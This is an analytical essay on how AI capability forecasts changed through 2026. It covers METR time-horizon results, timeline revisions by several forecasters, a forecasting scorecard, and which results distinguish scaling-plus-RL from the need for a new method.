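METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

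This is faster than most careful forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recalls that in January she predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours (about a work week) (Cotra, 2026). Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time implied two-week tasks around the start of 2028, but at the current rate models would reach them about a year sooner.

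Models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but designing a useful evaluation is a normal part of AI research.

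### How three forecasters changed their minds

Greenblatt started 2025 thinking that much more RL might soon bring models to eight-hour tasks. By August, GPT-5 had reached just over two hours. In his post for Redwood Research, he estimated that the length of tasks models could handle had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. The data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by the old pace. Progress was faster than before but slower than he had thought it might be. He cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

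His view of the route changed too. He now thought full automation before 2028 would probably require a large breakthrough, not just steady progress with known methods. This is an exception to the rule that early dates favour the existing recipe. If known methods look too slow to achieve full automation by a given date, its arrival before then suggests that somebody found something better, although the breakthrough could still be a better form of RL.

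Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than Greenblatt had thought it might happen. By April, his probability for the end of 2028 was just under 30%, higher than it had been before GPT-5.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, changed its dates in the same direction. Its automated-coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new tasks and the latest models had shown faster growth in AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he required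 for the milestone, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August, the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In the simple version that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes, Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects automated coding when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This reassuringly agrees with his earlier date, but his uplift estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

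The biggest revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

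Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

That relies heavily on one heavily redacted assessment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level, which METR would not have found surprising, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times that level. A surprise this large also suggests that the forecasting model was wrong, and its builders had not worked out why when they published the new dates. However, several of their simpler extrapolations also gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

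Dwarkesh Patel's revision is the most relevant to the route. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. One *AI 2027* author replied that the two disagreed only about learning on the job, and expected AI to match people at it by the end of 2028 because superhuman coders would speed up the research needed. In December 2025, Patel still thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

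By November 2026, results in mathematics had convinced Patel that models would soon automate AI research and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. He no longer thought models had to learn like people before they could automate AI research. His new view was close to the reply he had received in 2025.

All three forecasters now expect faster progress than they did in late 2025, but their views are not independent, so a mistake in the shared evidence would affect them all. Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt and Lifland in his estimate of coding uplift.

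### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025, he had joined LEAP, a forecasting panel that lets readers compare AI experts with the public and with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. These were some of the results:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Todd | Others | Result |
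|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | 23% | Well below Todd on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | About 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

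The FrontierMath score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd explains that he assumed progress would fall about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but it stayed on the faster one. His revenue forecast is the only one that may have been too optimistic.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were usually somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances leaders predict within six months take six to 18 months. Anthropic's forecast date is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's expectation, from March 2025, that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

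*AI 2027* was also somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and their group later raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

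Forecasters predicted some results accurately. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. These results suggest that people underestimated how fast models would improve at checkable tasks, but not how fast they would change the economy.

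### What the surveys asked

AI researchers' forecasts as a group were even further off on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI released its computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

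People who doubt the recipe often cite another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The phrase doesn't mention RL, and OpenAI had introduced o1 only about six months earlier, so some respondents might have been thinking of larger pretraining runs and others of the whole recipe.

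The AAAI question also sets no date, so the answers can't show which route respondents would expect if AGI came early. The forecaster in the earlier worked example, who gave the recipe a 40% chance of being enough, could have answered "unlikely" and still expected that AGI, if it came early, would probably come from that recipe. A better survey would include separate questions about pretraining alone and pretraining followed by RL, then a question about which method respondents would expect to be responsible if AGI arrived by 2031.

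LEAP's forecasts are more recent and easier to check, but the ones Todd reports are about benchmark scores, revenue and use at work. They show who expected fast progress, but not which method people thought would produce it.

### Which results separate the routes

A result favours one route over another only if advocates of the two routes gave it different probabilities. Suppose people who think imitating human data and then using reinforcement learning is enough gave a result a 60% chance, and people who think a new method is needed gave it 50%. The result would raise the probability that the first group is right from 40% to 44%. If the second group had given it a 10% chance, the probability would rise to 80%.

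These are some expectations that people stated in advance:

| View | Advance expectation | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs are enough | Ability keeps rising as loss falls | Loss fell faster in 2026 without a matching break in broad indexes of ability |
| Imitation, then RL, is enough | Pretraining, RL, longer thinking and agents keep improving models through 2028 (Todd) | All four still work |
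| The same | RL on checkable tasks improves messier work too (many in the industry) | Some transfer, but weak judgement |
| A new method is needed | Learning on the job stays far below human level for years (Patel, 2025) | Frequent updates in a few products |
| The same | A frozen model can't become an expert in an unfamiliar field (Byrnes) | Nobody has run the test |
| Automated research shortens the route | AI greatly speeds up research before it can work alone (*AI 2027*) | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, in METR's estimate |

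Growth in time horizons mainly supports earlier dates. It is evidence against the prediction that RL would stop working soon after o1, but Byrnes never denied that language models would get better at software. He doubts that they can keep building new knowledge, and week-long tasks with clear instructions hardly test that.

The mathematical results surprised nearly everybody, but they could still be evidence for one side. If believers in the recipe had given the results a 7% chance, as Todd did, and sceptics had given them 2%, someone who gave the recipe a 40% probability should raise it to 70%. The true effect is probably smaller, because proofs can be checked and can be built from existing concepts. A sceptic who mainly objected that models can't originate concepts had little reason to think such proofs much less likely than Todd did.

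Faster research at Anthropic is evidence for an early date whichever route succeeds, since automated researchers could improve the recipe or look for its replacement. If the milestone is automating AI research, it is also evidence for the recipe in particular, because models built with the recipe already do some of that research.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML. This suggests that RL, rather than better pretraining, drove the acceleration, because better pretraining should have sped up progress on WeirdML too, while recent RL training had not focused on that kind of test. The evidence is weak, however, because there is little early WeirdML data.

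Evidence about transfer comes closest to showing whether the existing recipe is enough or a new method is needed. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, Wiblin explains that people in the industry had hoped RL on mathematics and code would make models better at messier work, because training them to follow instructions had generalised remarkably well. During 2025, it became clear that reasoning was generalising far less. METR's judgement tasks also suggest limited transfer, as does the finding by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is evidence against the recipe working for nearly all cognitive work, but weaker evidence against it working for AI research, where far more of the work can be checked. Developers may also improve judgement by training on it directly.

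The order of future milestones could distinguish the routes more clearly than their dates. In his 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. Byrnes expects that kind of learning to come first, from a different algorithm.
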